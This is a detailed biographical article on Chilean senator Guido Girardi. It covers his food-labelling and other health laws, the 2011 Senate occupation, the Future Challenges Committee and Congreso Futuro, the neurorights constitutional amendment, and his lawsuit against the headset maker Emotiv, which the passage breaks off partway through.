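# Guido Girardi: physician, Chilean deputy and senator, and advocate of planning for the future

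## Medicine, party politics and health laws, 1961–2012

Guido Girardi Lavín (born 24 January 1961) is a Chilean physician and politician from Santiago. He belongs to the centre-left Party for Democracy (Partido por la Democracia, PPD) and sat in Chile's Congress as a deputy from 1994 to 2006, then as a senator for western Santiago until 2022. He was president of the Senate for a year in 2011–2012. His best-known health law put black octagons on Chilean food packages to warn of high sugar, saturated fat, salt or calories. He later turned to science policy and to the legal protection of brain activity, the subject of a constitutional amendment in 2021.

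Girardi took his medical degree at the University of Chile and directed Santiago's environmental health service before he entered Congress. His medical career is easily confused with that of his father, Guido Girardi Brière, who was also a physician and a PPD deputy. The father, a paediatrician who specialised in respiratory disease, helped found the PPD in 1987 and created Chile's national programme against acute respiratory infections in 1990. When the son moved up to the Senate in March 2006, the father succeeded him as deputy for the same Santiago district. Dorlach, in *Vorsicht*, a German article on the food law, calls the senator a paediatrician as well, and may have confused him with his father.

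### Congress, the PPD and the motion

The armed forces under Augusto Pinochet closed Congress after their 1973 coup, and it did not sit again until March 1990, when an elected president took office. The PPD was founded in the last years of the dictatorship. After 1990 it governed as part of the Concertación, a coalition of centre and centre-left parties that held the presidency for twenty years. Girardi joined the Chamber of Deputies in March 1994, at the start of its second term after the return to democracy. In December 2005 he won the Senate seat that Andrés Zaldívar, a Christian Democrat, had held.

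A Chilean bill has to pass both the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate. A bill introduced by members of Congress rather than the president is called a motion. A committee in the sponsors' chamber examines the motion, the full chamber votes on it, and the other chamber then does the same. A joint committee settles any differences. The president can sign the result or send it back with changes. A motion cannot propose public spending or taxes, because only the president can do that. The president can also declare a bill urgent, which forces Congress to debate it within a set time. In practice, a government bill takes 13 months on average and a motion 31, according to *Food Labeling and Advertising Law in Chile*, a World Bank case study (Azar Denecken, 2018).

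That may help explain why Girardi's main health laws either prohibit something or put a duty on private firms, which is roughly what a legislator can achieve without a budget.

### Fireworks and guarantee cheques

Law 19.680, of May 2000, amended the existing law on weapons and explosives to end the sale of fireworks to the general public and allow them only in regulated displays. It was meant to prevent severe burns among children and teenagers who handled fireworks at home. By 2004, when Edith Cornejo and colleagues published a study of the law's effect in a Chilean public health journal, cases of burned children had fallen by 85 percent. The percentage alone doesn't show how many fewer children were burned, but slowly changing habits are unlikely to explain such a large fall within four years.

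Law 20.394, of November 2009, forbids private clinics to make care conditional on a cheque or cash. Clinics could previously demand a cheque as a guarantee before they treated a patient. The law does not change the price of treatment, and the patient still owes the bill. Girardi also promoted Law 20.413, of January 2010, which wrote a principle of universal organ donation into the transplant law.

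### Who made the food law

The food labelling law, Law 20.606, took much longer and involved more people. *Structural responses to the obesity and non-communicable diseases epidemic* (Corvalán, Reyes and colleagues, 2013) traces it to a 2002 expert meeting of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which called for action against chronic diseases linked to diet. According to the paper, researchers led by Ricardo Uauy, a nutrition scientist at the University of Chile, brought the issue to the Senate, legislators from all parties joined the discussion, the Senate's health committee took it up, and a bill reached Congress in March 2007. Uauy is one of the paper's four authors, so this account is partly his own.

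Dorlach focuses on Girardi's political role, writing that he drafted the bill, introduced it and later organised the majority for it. EAT, which runs an international food forum, also credits him with first proposing the law in 2007. Both accounts of the law's origins can be true if the scientists identified the problem and supplied much of the content, while Girardi drafted the bill and kept pushing for it. He also worked with others in Congress. Azar Denecken attributes the proposal to a group of parliamentarians with support from the health ministry.

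The 2007 bill was in some ways stricter than the law it became. It would have banned unhealthy food from schools and from shops within 100 metres of them, its sale to children under 14, and its promotion with toys or other gifts. It took its definition of "unhealthy" from the British traffic-light label. President Michelle Bachelet backed the bill and added a ban on advertising infant formula, along with compulsory nutrition education and exercise three times a week in schools.

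Food companies opposed all of this openly. According to Corvalán and colleagues, their executives warned in the press against any regulation of the sector. While the health ministry was still negotiating a label with them, the companies put their own label, a table of guideline daily amounts, on packages and advertised it heavily. In *Chile*, an article on the warning labels and food marketing, Campbell (2022) argues that the industry also used the right to freedom of expression to fight the rules. Girardi in turn called big food companies "21st century pedophiles", according to a press report reproduced in the University of Toledo's *Chile* (2018). At the EAT forum in 2018, he argued more calmly that knowing what a product contains is a human right.

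Sebastián Piñera, whose right-wing government took office in 2010, vetoed the bill in May 2011. Girardi was by then president of the Senate, and Dorlach thinks the office gave him the influence he needed to assemble a majority. To get the law passed, its supporters gave up the traffic-light definition, the ban on advertising infant formula and a ban on selling unhealthy food in universities. The law also left the hours of school exercise unregulated, because the education ministry controls the curriculum. It is dated 6 July 2012, more than five years after the motion, which was about twice the average wait.

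### How the octagon works

The law restricts food "high" in certain nutrients, but Congress left the hardest question, how much counts as high, to the health ministry. The ministry's nutrition department was short of staff and in the middle of a reorganisation, so it turned to outside researchers, most of them from the University of Chile's Institute of Nutrition and Food Technology.

The researchers first proposed setting limits by dividing what an adult should eat in a day by the number of servings likely to contain a lot of each nutrient. This gave 18 grams of sugar per serving (90 grams over five servings) and 200 kilocalories of energy (2,000 over ten). To stop companies from avoiding the limits by declaring tiny portions, they proposed treating any serving below 50 grams as 50 grams.

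The ministry's decree of April 2015 stopped using serving sizes and set limits per 100 grams or 100 millilitres. These limits are simpler to check but lenient on food that people eat in large portions, a weakness Corvalán and colleagues had pointed out. The limits tightened in three phases to give manufacturers time to change their recipes.

| Limit | From June 2016 | From June 2018 | From June 2019 |
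|---|---|---|---|
| Solid food, per 100 g: energy | 350 kcal | 300 kcal | 275 kcal |
| Solid food: sodium | 800 mg | 500 mg | 400 mg |
| Solid food: sugars | 22.5 g | 15 g | 10 g |
| Solid food: saturated fat | 6 g | 5 g | 4 g |
| Liquids, per 100 ml: energy | 100 kcal | 80 kcal | 70 kcal |
| Liquids: sodium | 100 mg | 100 mg | 100 mg |
| Liquids: sugars | 6 g | 5 g | 5 g |
| Liquids: saturated fat | 3 g | 3 g | 3 g |

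A packaged food gets one octagon for each limit it exceeds, up to four. A biscuit with 20 grams of sugar per 100 grams, for example, did not need a sugar octagon in 2016 but did in 2018. The rule covers only products with added sugar, sodium or saturated fat, so plain nuts need no octagon, however many calories they contain.

To choose the shape of the warning, a committee of epidemiologists, nutritionists and marketing experts commissioned 15 designs and tested them on a yoghurt pot. They picked yoghurt because Chileans do not think of it as unhealthy. The respondents were 1,300 low- to middle-income women who ran households in the Santiago region. A black and white octagon with the words "Excess of" did best on visibility, comprehension and effect on willingness to buy, provided it filled at least a tenth of the front of the package. The final wording is the milder "High in". In further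 tests, about 7 percent of poorer women and 9 percent of adolescents misread the warning or said it made them want the product more.

Schools also may not sell, promote or give away products that carry an octagon, and manufacturers may not market them to children under 14. *Front-of-Pack Labeling in Chile* lists cartoon characters, child actors, toys, contests and games among the forbidden marketing techniques. From 2018, television channels could not advertise these products between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., regardless of the audience.

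The rules took effect in late June 2016, nine years after the motion. In Transitions Online's *The Sweet Fruits of the Chilean War on Sugar*, Girardi holds up an Oreo, whose packet carries all four octagonal warning labels. He thinks an adult may still buy the biscuits with a bad conscience but will not buy them for a child.

### What people bought

The most thorough test of that expectation uses shopping records. Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024), in *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, followed 2,844 urban households from July 2013 to June 2019 and matched each product they bought to its nutrition table. Because the law applied to the whole country at once, there was no unaffected group for comparison. The researchers instead projected the trend from the three years before the law and measured how far actual purchases departed from it.

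In the second phase, sugar bought in products over the limits was 36.8 percent below the projection, and calories from those products were 23 percent below, partly because people switched to unlabelled products. Across all food and drink in the study, sugar was down 20.2 percent, sodium 13.8 percent and calories 8.3 percent, or about 36 kilocalories per person per day. Most of the reduction came from drinks, where calories fell by about a quarter, compared with less than 4 percent for food.

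The reliability of these numbers depends on the projection. An earlier analysis, *Changes in food purchases after the Chilean policies on food labelling* (2021), followed 2,381 households from January 2015, so it had only eighteen months of data from before the law. It estimated that total calories purchased fell by 3.5 percent during the first phase. Taillie and colleagues, using a longer period before the law, estimate a fall of 8.8 percent for the same phase, and they acknowledge that some of their results change when they shorten that period. Both analyses find a fall, but its size is too uncertain to state to a decimal place.

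A change to Chile's tax on sugary drinks in October 2014, less than two years before the octagons appeared, further complicates the findings on drinks. Taillie and colleagues adjust for the tax in their model. Sehgal, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Beverage Reformulation and Sustained Consumer Behavior Change*, start their count after the tax change and ask instead whether the sugar disappeared because companies changed the drinks or because shoppers changed their habits.

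Sugar from drinks fell from 17.1 grams per person per day before the law to 13.2 in the first phase and 11.2 in the second. New recipes for existing drinks account for 1.1 grams of the first drop of 3.9 and smaller purchases for 1.2, and overall Sehgal and colleagues judge that companies and shoppers contributed about equally. Shoppers contributed most of the further drop of 2.0 grams in the second phase, with 1.1 from switching to other drinks and 0.8 from buying less, against 0.3 from new recipes. This is evidence against the worry that people would stop noticing the octagons after a year or two, but it doesn't prove that the octagons caused the later decline. The figures only compare periods, with no estimate of what would have happened anyway, and the television ban began at the start of the second phase.

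Companies also changed their foods, though often only as much as they had to, since a fixed limit gives them no reason to go further once they are below it. In *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*, Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025) found further cuts in sugar after the final phase. Sehgal and colleagues note that these cuts were concentrated in products already close to a limit.

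In schools, where the law bans the products outright, the change looks larger. Fretes, Corvalán and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in children’s and adolescents’ dietary intake*, asked about the diets of 349 children each year. Sugar's share of the energy the children consumed at school was 11.8 percentage points lower in 2019 than in 2016. The children's diets were measured by recall of a single day's food, which is unreliable for any one child but acceptable for an average. Contrary to the companies' economic warnings, the Global Food Research Program's *Chile curbing children’s weight gain with food labels and marketing limits* reports that the law did not raise food prices or reduce jobs or wages. The programme, based at the University of North Carolina, is not a neutral party, since its founder, Barry Popkin, co-wrote several of the evaluations.

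### Whether children became less heavy

Girardi and the researchers wanted to reduce obesity, and healthier shopping is only a step towards that. Until 2026 nobody had linked the law to children's weight. Paraje, Valdés and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *The impact of Chile’s multipronged food labelling and advertising law*, using school records of 321,597 children aged four to six. They compared how the share of overweight children changed between prekindergarten and first grade in two groups. The first group started in 2012 and 2013 and finished first grade before the law took effect. The second started in 2014 and 2015, and the law took effect before they finished first grade.

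After 18 months under the law, girls were 2.85 percent less likely to be overweight or obese than expected from the trend among earlier pupils, and boys were 2.40 percent less likely. Paraje and colleagues express these falls relative to starting rates of roughly 48 percent for girls and 52 percent for boys, so the difference is a little over one child in a hundred. This is small, but it reflects only the first and mildest set of limits.

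The comparison assumes that, without the law, excess weight would have changed in the same way in both groups of children. The data from before 2016 support this for boys, but less well for girls, because the girls who started in 2014 were already gaining excess weight somewhat faster than the earlier pupils. If that trend had continued, it would have hidden part of the law's effect rather than exaggerated it. It still weakens the comparison, and Paraje and colleagues advise caution about the girls' result. Nobody can check the assumption for the children with 18 months of exposure, because they were measured only once before the law.

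Xing and Wu (2026), in *Institutional gatekeeping of food and beverage marketing in schools and youth sport*, compare this result with a less encouraging one. A study of the same school surveillance system compared whole grades from year to year between 2013 and 2019 and found no sustained decline in overweight or obesity after the law. Both findings can be true, because obesity can rise more slowly than it would have without the law and still not fall. An effect of one child in a hundred is also hard to detect among the ordinary differences between one year's pupils and the next.

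Some of the children who most needed the benefit also seem not to have received it. Paraje and colleagues found no significant effect among children whose mothers had not finished high school, about 15 percent of the sample, or among those in rural schools. In the shopping records, by contrast, poorer and richer households cut their calories by nearly the same proportion. But the "poorer" group in that analysis includes about three quarters of all households, so it could easily mask a weak response among the least educated, and the shopping panel excludes rural areas. Paraje and colleagues suggest more tailored communication for less educated families, closer links with school meals, and measures aimed at the small rural shops and informal markets where fewer products carry an octagon.

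## The Senate presidency and the turn to science, 2011–2019

Girardi was president of the Senate from 15 March 2011 to 20 March 2012. Senators elect their president from among themselves, and the parties that supported Piñera's government were a minority, so the opposition could choose. It seems to have rotated the office among its parties, since a Christian Democrat held it before Girardi and a Socialist after him. Víctor Pérez, a senator of the right-wing Independent Democratic Union (UDI), later said that the Concertación would have to answer to the country for making Girardi president of the Senate.

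The president of the Senate calls and chairs its sittings, directs debate and represents the Senate in public. He is also responsible for order in the building under rule 23 of the Senate, as set out in the Chilean press reports collected in Archivo Chile's *Ataque frontal de la derecha y el gobierno contra Giraldi* (2011). He may call in the police if he thinks it necessary, clear the public galleries after two ignored warnings, and report people who cause disorder to the courts. In October 2011 Girardi refused to use those powers.

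### The occupation of the old Congress

By then students had been protesting for almost six months for free public education. In August Girardi and Patricio Melero, the UDI deputy who presided over the lower house, had invited them to bring their demands to Congress, but according to Melero they did not accept. On 19 October Melero had riot police clear protesters from the public gallery in Valparaíso, where Congress now sits. The next day about 60 school students, parents and environmentalists walked into the old Congress building in Santiago, which the Senate still uses. They wanted a referendum to change the constitution, and their banner read "Plebiscite now".

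Girardi was at a lunch at the United States embassy. In his absence, two senators agreed with the group that there would be no police as long as nobody damaged the historic furniture, according to El Mostrador's *Estudiantes y ecologistas se toman dependencias del Senado en Santiago* (2011) and other reports from that day. That afternoon a budget subcommittee met in the building with the education minister, Felipe Bulnes. Protesters burst in, climbed on the table and threw coins at Bulnes as he left. A window broke on his way out. According to the Associated Press report in The Nation's *Students Briefly Occupy Chile’s Senate Building*, a young protester broke it, but a student spokesman said the minister's bodyguards had smashed it to get him out.

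When Girardi arrived, he promised the occupiers that the police would not come in, and he turned down the interior minister's offer to send them. The protesters left after eight hours, once opposition legislators promised a bill for a referendum on education, according to a news report reposted in kmallnews' *Chilean students occupy congress to press demands* (2011).

The government was furious. Its spokesman, Andrés Chadwick, accused Girardi of lacking the courage to enforce the law and said that no earlier Senate president had allowed such a thing. Hernán Larraín, who led the UDI senators, complained that the Senate's leadership had cleared the galleries for much less. Some of Girardi's allies were unhappy too. Ignacio Walker, president of the Christian Democrats, said that the least the second-highest authority in the state could do was condemn the violence. LatinNews' *Fault lines of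 democracy shift* (2011) describes the refusal as a populist gesture from a coalition seeking relevance, and as a disturbing precedent.

Girardi answered that police force would always be his last resort, and that he would rather lose the presidency than use force first. Aldo Cornejo, who led the Christian Democrat deputies, called the occupation unacceptable but thought Girardi was right to end it by talking.

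Rule 23 lets the president decide whether to call the police, so Girardi did not break it. His critics have a stronger case about the consequences. A small group stopped legislators from discussing a budget and left with the promise of a bill, which could easily encourage other groups to try the same. But the occupiers went without a fight, and the subcommittee lost only the days from Thursday to Monday.

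Larraín and Francisco Chahuán, who led the senators of the other right-wing party, National Renewal, told Girardi that to avoid a censure motion he had to condemn the occupation, apologise to Bulnes, consider legal action, tighten security and open internal inquiries. The next day Girardi said that the protesters had behaved wrongly and that Congress should apologise to Bulnes, but he also said that the minister was not up to his own job. Larraín was sure Girardi would never take the protesters to court. That evening the two parties announced the motion. It needed a majority of all sitting senators, which the two parties did not have on their own, and Girardi stayed in office until the following March.

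The students kept talking to Girardi, and in November their leaders approached his and Melero's advisers to arrange meetings before the budget debate, according to a press report kept by Archivo Chile (2011).

### Why he turned to the future

Girardi gave an account of that year in *Our challenge is to democratize the future* (2021), an interview for CILAC, a Latin American science forum. He starts with his education at a French school, his environmentalism and, above all, Edgar Morin, the French philosopher he calls his teacher. Morin's "complex thought" is an attempt to understand whole problems, which academic disciplines tend to divide into parts.

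When he became president of the Senate, Girardi says, he saw that schools, health services, parties and companies still followed a design from the second industrial revolution, with a few people at the top giving orders to everyone below. He thinks this design suited a slower, simpler world, and that the people who understand today's world have left politics. By his account, intellectuals and scientists worked inside the state and the parties in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries but are now in universities and civil society, so a government that wants good answers has to look for them there.

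The food labelling law is a decent example of this, but the outside researchers behind its limits mostly worked at the University of Chile, a state university. "Left the ministries and the parties" would be more accurate than "left the state".

His other complaint is that politicians deal with whatever is urgent, and nobody represents the people who will live with the results, because "the future does not vote". This seems to be the strongest part of his case, and it does not depend on any theory of civilisations. It also explains why he wanted a permanent body and not just better advice on individual bills.

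His argument that the digital age is unlike anything before it is less convincing. He says nerve impulses travel at 120 metres per second and electronic signals at 300 million, so human institutions cannot keep up. But telegraph signals were already much faster than nerves in the nineteenth century, when the institutions he calls obsolete were taking shape. The speed of a signal also has little bearing on how fast a parliament needs to decide.

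Girardi gave this account ten years later, when he had two institutions to explain, so his reasoning may have been less tidy in 2011. He never mentions the student protests in the interview, although protesters climbing on a committee's table because they did not expect a hearing would have illustrated his point.

### Scientists at the committee table

The Future Challenges Committee grew out of conversations in 2011 between Girardi, the Chilean Academy of Sciences and a group of universities. *Chile tiene Futuro desde sus Territorios* (Girardi, Hoehn and colleagues, 2022), the committee's report on its own work, lists senators Girardi, Ximena Rincón, Carlos Cantero, Jovino Novoa and Chahuán as founders. Novoa and Chahuán came from the two parties that had announced the censure motion, so support for the project extended well beyond Girardi's allies.

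The committee still had five senators in 2018–2022, and Girardi chaired it. University rectors, members of the Academy and people from research centres take part in its discussions. Under a later agreement, they can also give their opinion in any other Senate legislative committee.

CILAC's introduction to the interview goes further and states that any participant can present bills. Girardi similarly writes in the committee's report that rectors and scientists can present bills that the committee must then process. Taken literally, both claims are wrong, because only the president and members of Congress can introduce a bill in Chile. Felipe Rivera, an adviser at the Library of Congress who wrote the report's chapter on working methods, explains more precisely that the scientists can speak but not vote.

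The bills support Rivera's account. The report lists three from the committee's expert groups, on neurorights, digital platforms, and teaching in hospitals and clinics. Senators introduced all three as motions, and all five committee members signed the first two. A scientist can suggest a subject, help write the text and argue for it in person, but a senator has to sign the bill, and it needs the same votes in both chambers as any other motion.

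This is still more than scientists usually get from a parliament. Most committees call in experts for hearings on existing bills, which in Chile often come from the government with a deadline. The Future Challenges Committee mostly chooses its own subjects and does not work to the government's deadlines. Universities, technology companies, civil society groups and speakers at Congreso Futuro suggest subjects to it.

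Rivera describes a four-level scale that the committee then uses to decide whether a subject deserves its time. The lowest level covers developments whose effects nobody has measured yet. The second covers those that change the direction of an existing trend, such as cryptocurrencies, and the third covers those that change how people live, such as genetics. The highest level covers anything that could alter human experience as a whole, such as the climate crisis and artificial intelligence. The scale ranks developments by the size of their potential effects without accounting for likelihood, so the committee could prioritize a dramatic but improbable forecast over a duller, more certain problem. Rivera adds that the committee also considers when the effects would arrive.

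Once the committee takes up a subject, it can set up an expert group. The one on green hydrogen had more than 100 participants. The report covers fifteen groups from 2018–2022. Seven worked on evidence for public policy, in areas such as space and genomic medicine, and five drafted national strategies, including one on artificial intelligence that Girardi says they handed to President Piñera. Only the other three ended in bills. A space programme or a hydrogen industry would need public money, which a motion cannot propose. Partly for this reason, much of what the committee produces is advice, which a government can ignore.

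Rivera also counts companies and entrepreneurs as part of the committee's network. Including them makes sense on a subject like data centres, because firms know things that academics do not. But a firm that wants to build data centres has commercial as well as scientific reasons to speak, so the phrase "scientists at the table" describes the arrangement a little too favourably.

### Congreso Futuro

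Girardi and Melero launched Congreso Futuro in early December 2011, about six weeks after they had responded very differently to protesters. The forum was part of the Chilean Congress's bicentennial celebrations. Piñera, whose ministers had attacked Girardi in October, came to welcome the Nobel laureates and other scientists.

Later editions have been held over a week in January, with guests from abroad giving public talks and debating with Chilean researchers. Girardi calls the forum a "laboratory of social innovation". He wanted to extend discussion of new technologies beyond a small elite and to supply the committee with ideas. According to Rivera, some forum speakers prompted work in the committee, and some of the committee's subjects later came up at the forum.

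The Senate still organised the forum in 2016, and its report (Senado de Chile, 2016) calls that year's event the largest so far. The Senate had extended it by two and a half days, to six, and added a parallel programme in communes and regions outside the main venue. It presumably covered part of the cost with its own staff and budget. CILAC reports that none of the more than 30 Nobel laureates who had taken part by 2021 charged for a talk. Fundación Encuentros del Futuro, whose executive vice president is Girardi, now produces the event. Since the Senate spent years building up the forum's name, it is fair to ask how the foundation pays for it and what it earns.

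The audience figures come from the organisers, who reported 45,000 visitors and a million online viewers for 2019. CILAC's introduction puts attendance over the first ten years at nearly three million. That total must include online viewers, since ten editions the size of the 2019 one would draw only 450,000 visitors, and even the latest edition drew only a little over 65,000 in person, according to Marca Chile's *Congreso Futuro democratizes knowledge and serves as a barometer of the future* (2026). It may also count people who watched in several years more than once. None of these figures shows whether the talks changed what legislators did, for which the neurorights bills are better evidence.

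In January 2019 the news site El Mostrador reported on Girardi's plans to take the forum abroad, under a headline that said he had grown fangs and wanted to capitalise on it globally. The suspicion is understandable, because a politician who presides over a stage full of Nobel laureates benefits from it himself. Girardi made a general case for looking abroad in the committee's report three years later, arguing that a small country can export ideas as well as copper, salmon and wine. He also thinks that national governments are too small to govern cyberspace. Both could be good reasons for taking the forum abroad, even if he could also benefit from doing so.

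### The Ministry of Science

A 2018 law created Chile's first science ministry. Girardi writes that the committee promoted the law, helped draft it and helped it through Congress, after many meetings with Bachelet and Piñera. He says the ministry came from bringing together political will and scientific knowledge, which was the committee's purpose.

Because a ministry costs money, a president had to introduce the bill, and two presidents from opposing coalitions had to support it or at least not stop it. Scientists had their own reasons to press for a ministry. Rivera writes that politicians had long shown little interest in their concerns, and that before 2018 no public institution both planned science strategy and talked regularly with researchers. The committee made a real contribution by giving scientists a place to make that case while governments changed. The claim about drafting, however,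 is Girardi's own, made in a book for which he was general editor.

### The SQM meetings

Girardi's contacts in these years with SQM, a Chilean mining company that produces lithium and fertilisers in the northern desert, drew unwelcome attention. La Tercera's *Historias que unen al PPD con SQM* reports that from 2011, the year Girardi became president of the Senate, he built a relationship with SQM's general manager, Patricio Contesse, and met him at least three times. He was also one of the first PPD leaders to travel with Contesse to the company's sites at María Elena and San Pedro de Atacama. The headline also mentions a project with "la UC", the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile.

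The meetings and the trip were not offences in themselves, but prosecutors' later allegations about the company made them look worse. According to the charges in *Veredicto SQM* (2025), Contesse arranged 898 fee receipts and 182 invoices with various people between 2008 and 2014 for services that nobody provided. These totalled almost 5.9 billion pesos, and the alleged loss to the treasury was about 2 billion.

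In October 2025 the court acquitted Contesse, along with the former senator Pablo Longueira and the presidential candidate Marco Enríquez-Ominami. Senator Claudia Pascual, in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Es como decir nunca hicieron nada* (2025), said that the prosecutors owed the country an explanation, because people had admitted to false invoices early in the investigation. The trial was about those invoices and the financing of politics, so the acquittal does not settle whether the president of the Senate should have been travelling with the head of a large mining company.

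## Neurorights in the constitution and in court, 2020–2023

Girardi got the idea for his constitutional amendment from Rafael Yuste, a Columbia University neurobiologist who spoke at Congreso Futuro. Yuste works on neurotechnology, which covers any device that records or alters brain activity. Established medical uses include cochlear implants for deaf people and electrodes that ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Consumers can also buy devices such as headsets that pick up electrical signals through the scalp and estimate how stressed or attentive the wearer is.

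In 2017 Yuste, the philosopher Sara Goering and colleagues, who called themselves the Morningside Group, published *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* in *Nature*. The priorities were privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. The group worried that companies would collect brain recordings without proper permission, that a device could change what its user wants without the user noticing, that only some people could afford a better memory, and that devices connected to the brain would use biased algorithms. Its proposals grew into a list of five new human rights, or neurorights: mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to augmentation and protection from algorithmic bias.

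Yuste came to Congreso Futuro three times and, by Girardi's account, raised the danger on his second visit. *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026), a critical article in a Universidad de Valparaíso journal, says that he and Girardi began working together systematically in 2019.

Girardi described the technology more dramatically than Yuste did. According to the official record of the amendment, Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), he told the Senate in December 2020 that devices could already read thoughts, emotions and even the unconscious, and could plant thoughts that a person would take for their own. He also said that Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, had built an interface that passes thoughts from one brain to another. But his own motion describes Neuralink's demonstration of August 2020 as a wireless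 implant that recorded the neural activity of a pig running around its pen. Yuste told the committee that nobody was yet selling a neurotechnology product that should cause concern. He said Facebook was working on a system to turn thoughts into text and was next aiming for a vocabulary of a hundred words.

### Changing article 19

On 7 October 2020 Girardi and four other senators introduced two motions, one to amend the constitution and one for an ordinary law. His co-sponsors were the Christian Democrat Carolina Goic, the Socialist Alfonso De Urresti, Juan Antonio Coloma of the UDI, and Francisco Chahuán of National Renewal, who had threatened Girardi with a censure motion nine years earlier.

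The constitutional motion, Bulletin 13827-19, concerned article 19, number 1, which guarantees the right to life and to physical and psychological integrity. The first draft barred any authority or individual from using technology to increase, reduce or disturb a person's integrity without consent. Only a law could limit this right or set the rules for consent. María Teresa Muñoz, a vice-rector of the Catholic University of Maule, pointed out that this wording apparently allowed someone to disturb another person's integrity if that person agreed.

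Paulina Ramos, a bioethics lawyer at the Pontifical Catholic University, asked why the new text belonged under integrity when number 4 of the same article already protected privacy. The lawyer Ciro Colombara answered that reading a mind invades privacy, but changing what a person wants goes further, because it takes away the ability to decide. His distinction is a good reason to consider both rights, but less clearly a reason to add anything to number 1, which already covered psychological integrity.

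In January 2021 the government and two of the sponsors proposed different replacements. President Piñera's version was a general statement that scientific progress should serve people and respect their lives and integrity. It did not mention the brain. Coloma wanted to protect identity and freedom from changes caused by medical interventions. Girardi's version was the strictest. It created a right to "brain inviolability" and allowed others to access, record or alter neural activity only in cases set by law and with consent. It also added mental privacy and neural data to number 4.

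The science ministry and the senators' advisers combined the three versions, and the result is closer to Piñera's than to Girardi's. Under the text in force, scientific and technological development must serve people and respect life and physical and psychological integrity. A law must set the requirements, conditions and restrictions for its use on people, and must give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. The version that left the Senate only required the law to "tend" towards that protection.

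The amendment includes none of Yuste's five rights by name and omits the first draft's consent rule. It states a broad principle and instructs Congress to pass a law, so much of its practical value depends on whether Congress does so.

Amending this part of the constitution required the votes of two thirds of all sitting legislators. In the Senate, 37 of 43 senators approved the motion in general on 16 December 2020 and 39 approved the final Senate text on 21 April 2021, with nobody against. The Chamber of Deputies passed it by 143 votes to none, with one abstention. Piñera promulgated it as Law 21.383 on 14 October 2021, and the official gazette published it on 25 October.

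Girardi chaired the committee that handled the motion and presented it to the full Senate, where the chair stopped his speech after eighteen minutes. He also won over Piñera, who offered to promote the idea among other South American governments. The German film director Werner Herzog sat in on one committee session because he was making a documentary on the subject.

Girardi gave most of the credit for the amendment to others, telling the Senate in April 2021 that Yuste's group had written all of it, with Chilean universities closely involved. That may be roughly true of the first draft, but the senators that day were considering the version that the ministry and the advisers had put together a few weeks earlier.

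### The law that was supposed to follow

The second motion, Bulletin 13828-19, was meant to supply the detail. It defined neural data as information obtained, directly or indirectly, from patterns of activity in neurons. It prohibited interference with a person's neural connections without informed consent and required consent forms to list a device's possible physical, cognitive and emotional effects. The state would promote neuroscience and fair access to its results.

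Yuste called the approach behind these rules the "medical model". A brain headset bought in a shop came under consumer law, which offered little protection. The bill would have regulated such headsets as medical devices and required the kind of consent that doctors need from a patient. Girardi, who had promoted a transplant law in 2010, wanted neural data to have the same status as organs. He also suggested criminal penalties for misuse, like those for organ trafficking.

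The comparison with organs works for consent, since in both cases a person gives up something intimate and should know what will happen to it. It works less well for augmentation. Yuste proposed that medical panels decide who receives a device that improves the mind, as they do for transplants. But doctors ration organs because they are scarce, whereas manufacturers can make enough headsets to meet demand.

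Several experts the committee invited found problems in the text. Pedro Maldonado, who heads the neuroscience department at the University of Chile, thought the definition of neural data was too narrow because some techniques measure blood flow in the brain rather than the neurons themselves, and a company might use them to avoid the law. He also warned that scientists do not know enough to list every cognitive and emotional effect of a device, so requiring such a list could stop useful research. Andrés Varela, of the Catholic University of the Most Holy Conception, noticed that the bill concentrated on medicine and research and left out the police, the courts and employers, who can pressure people to consent. Girardi promised to include them.

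The most serious objection concerns patients who cannot consent. Belisario and colleagues, drawing on earlier criticism by Chilean researchers, argue that the bill would bar these patients from using brain-computer interfaces, which may be the only way for some paralysed people to communicate. Its definition of neurotechnology was so wide that it could also hinder deep brain stimulation, electroconvulsive therapy and brain monitoring during surgery. After a stroke or a serious injury, there is often no time to ask for consent. Yuste answered most such worries by saying that Chile's existing health code would cover them. Because the bill itself contains a prohibition, an explicit exception for treatment would have been safer than relying on another law.

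Since 2021, the constitution has required a law to protect brain activity, but the bill written for that purpose was still pending when Belisario and colleagues published their article in 2026. They thought the stalled bill was unlikely to revive, since the president had not renewed its urgent status.

The committee's motion on digital platforms does not appear to have become law either. Girardi described it to the committee as a complement to the neurorights bill, aimed at companies that use personal data to predict and steer behaviour. He told the Senate that neurotechnology went much further than the platforms because it could act directly on the brain, while the platforms had to work from data about people's behaviour.

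### Girardi v. Emotiv

In March 2022, the month his Senate term ended, Girardi received an Insight headset he had ordered from the website of Emotiv, a San Francisco company. The device is a headband with sensors that measure the brain's electrical activity, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). The recordings provide information about the wearer's movements, preferences, reaction times and mental activity.

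According to the Supreme Court's ruling (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023), Girardi next opened an account on Emotiv's cloud service and accepted the terms. He then installed its software and accepted them again. The recordings of his brain activity went to Emotiv's cloud, and he could not export them because he had the free licence rather than the paid one.

He brought a protection action, a fast claim against an act that violates a right listed in the constitution. He argued that Emotiv had exposed him to hacking, surveillance, the sale of his data and its use for purposes he had not agreed to, and that someone might identify the person behind an anonymous brain recording. Emotiv also kept brain data for scientific and historical research after a user closed the account, which he considered a breach of the right to deletion in Law 19.628, Chile's data protection law. He asked the court to order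 Emotiv to delete his data, change its privacy policy for Chilean users and stop selling the Insight in Chile until it had done so.

Emotiv accused Girardi of misusing the procedure. It said that he had given express consent, that the Insight was not a medical device, and that the risks he listed were hypothetical and would apply to any online service that handles personal data. The company said it followed the European Union's data protection rules, which are stricter than Chile's, and stored users' identities separately from their other data. It also said that Girardi could have withdrawn his consent at any time but had never asked to, and that he had not answered its emails. Emotiv argued that the research data was fully anonymous and therefore statistical information, which the data protection law does not cover.

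The courts also consulted the authorities. The Public Health Institute and the health ministry replied that the Insight needed no health authorisation. The customs service said that the device did need an import certificate, which the service could not find.

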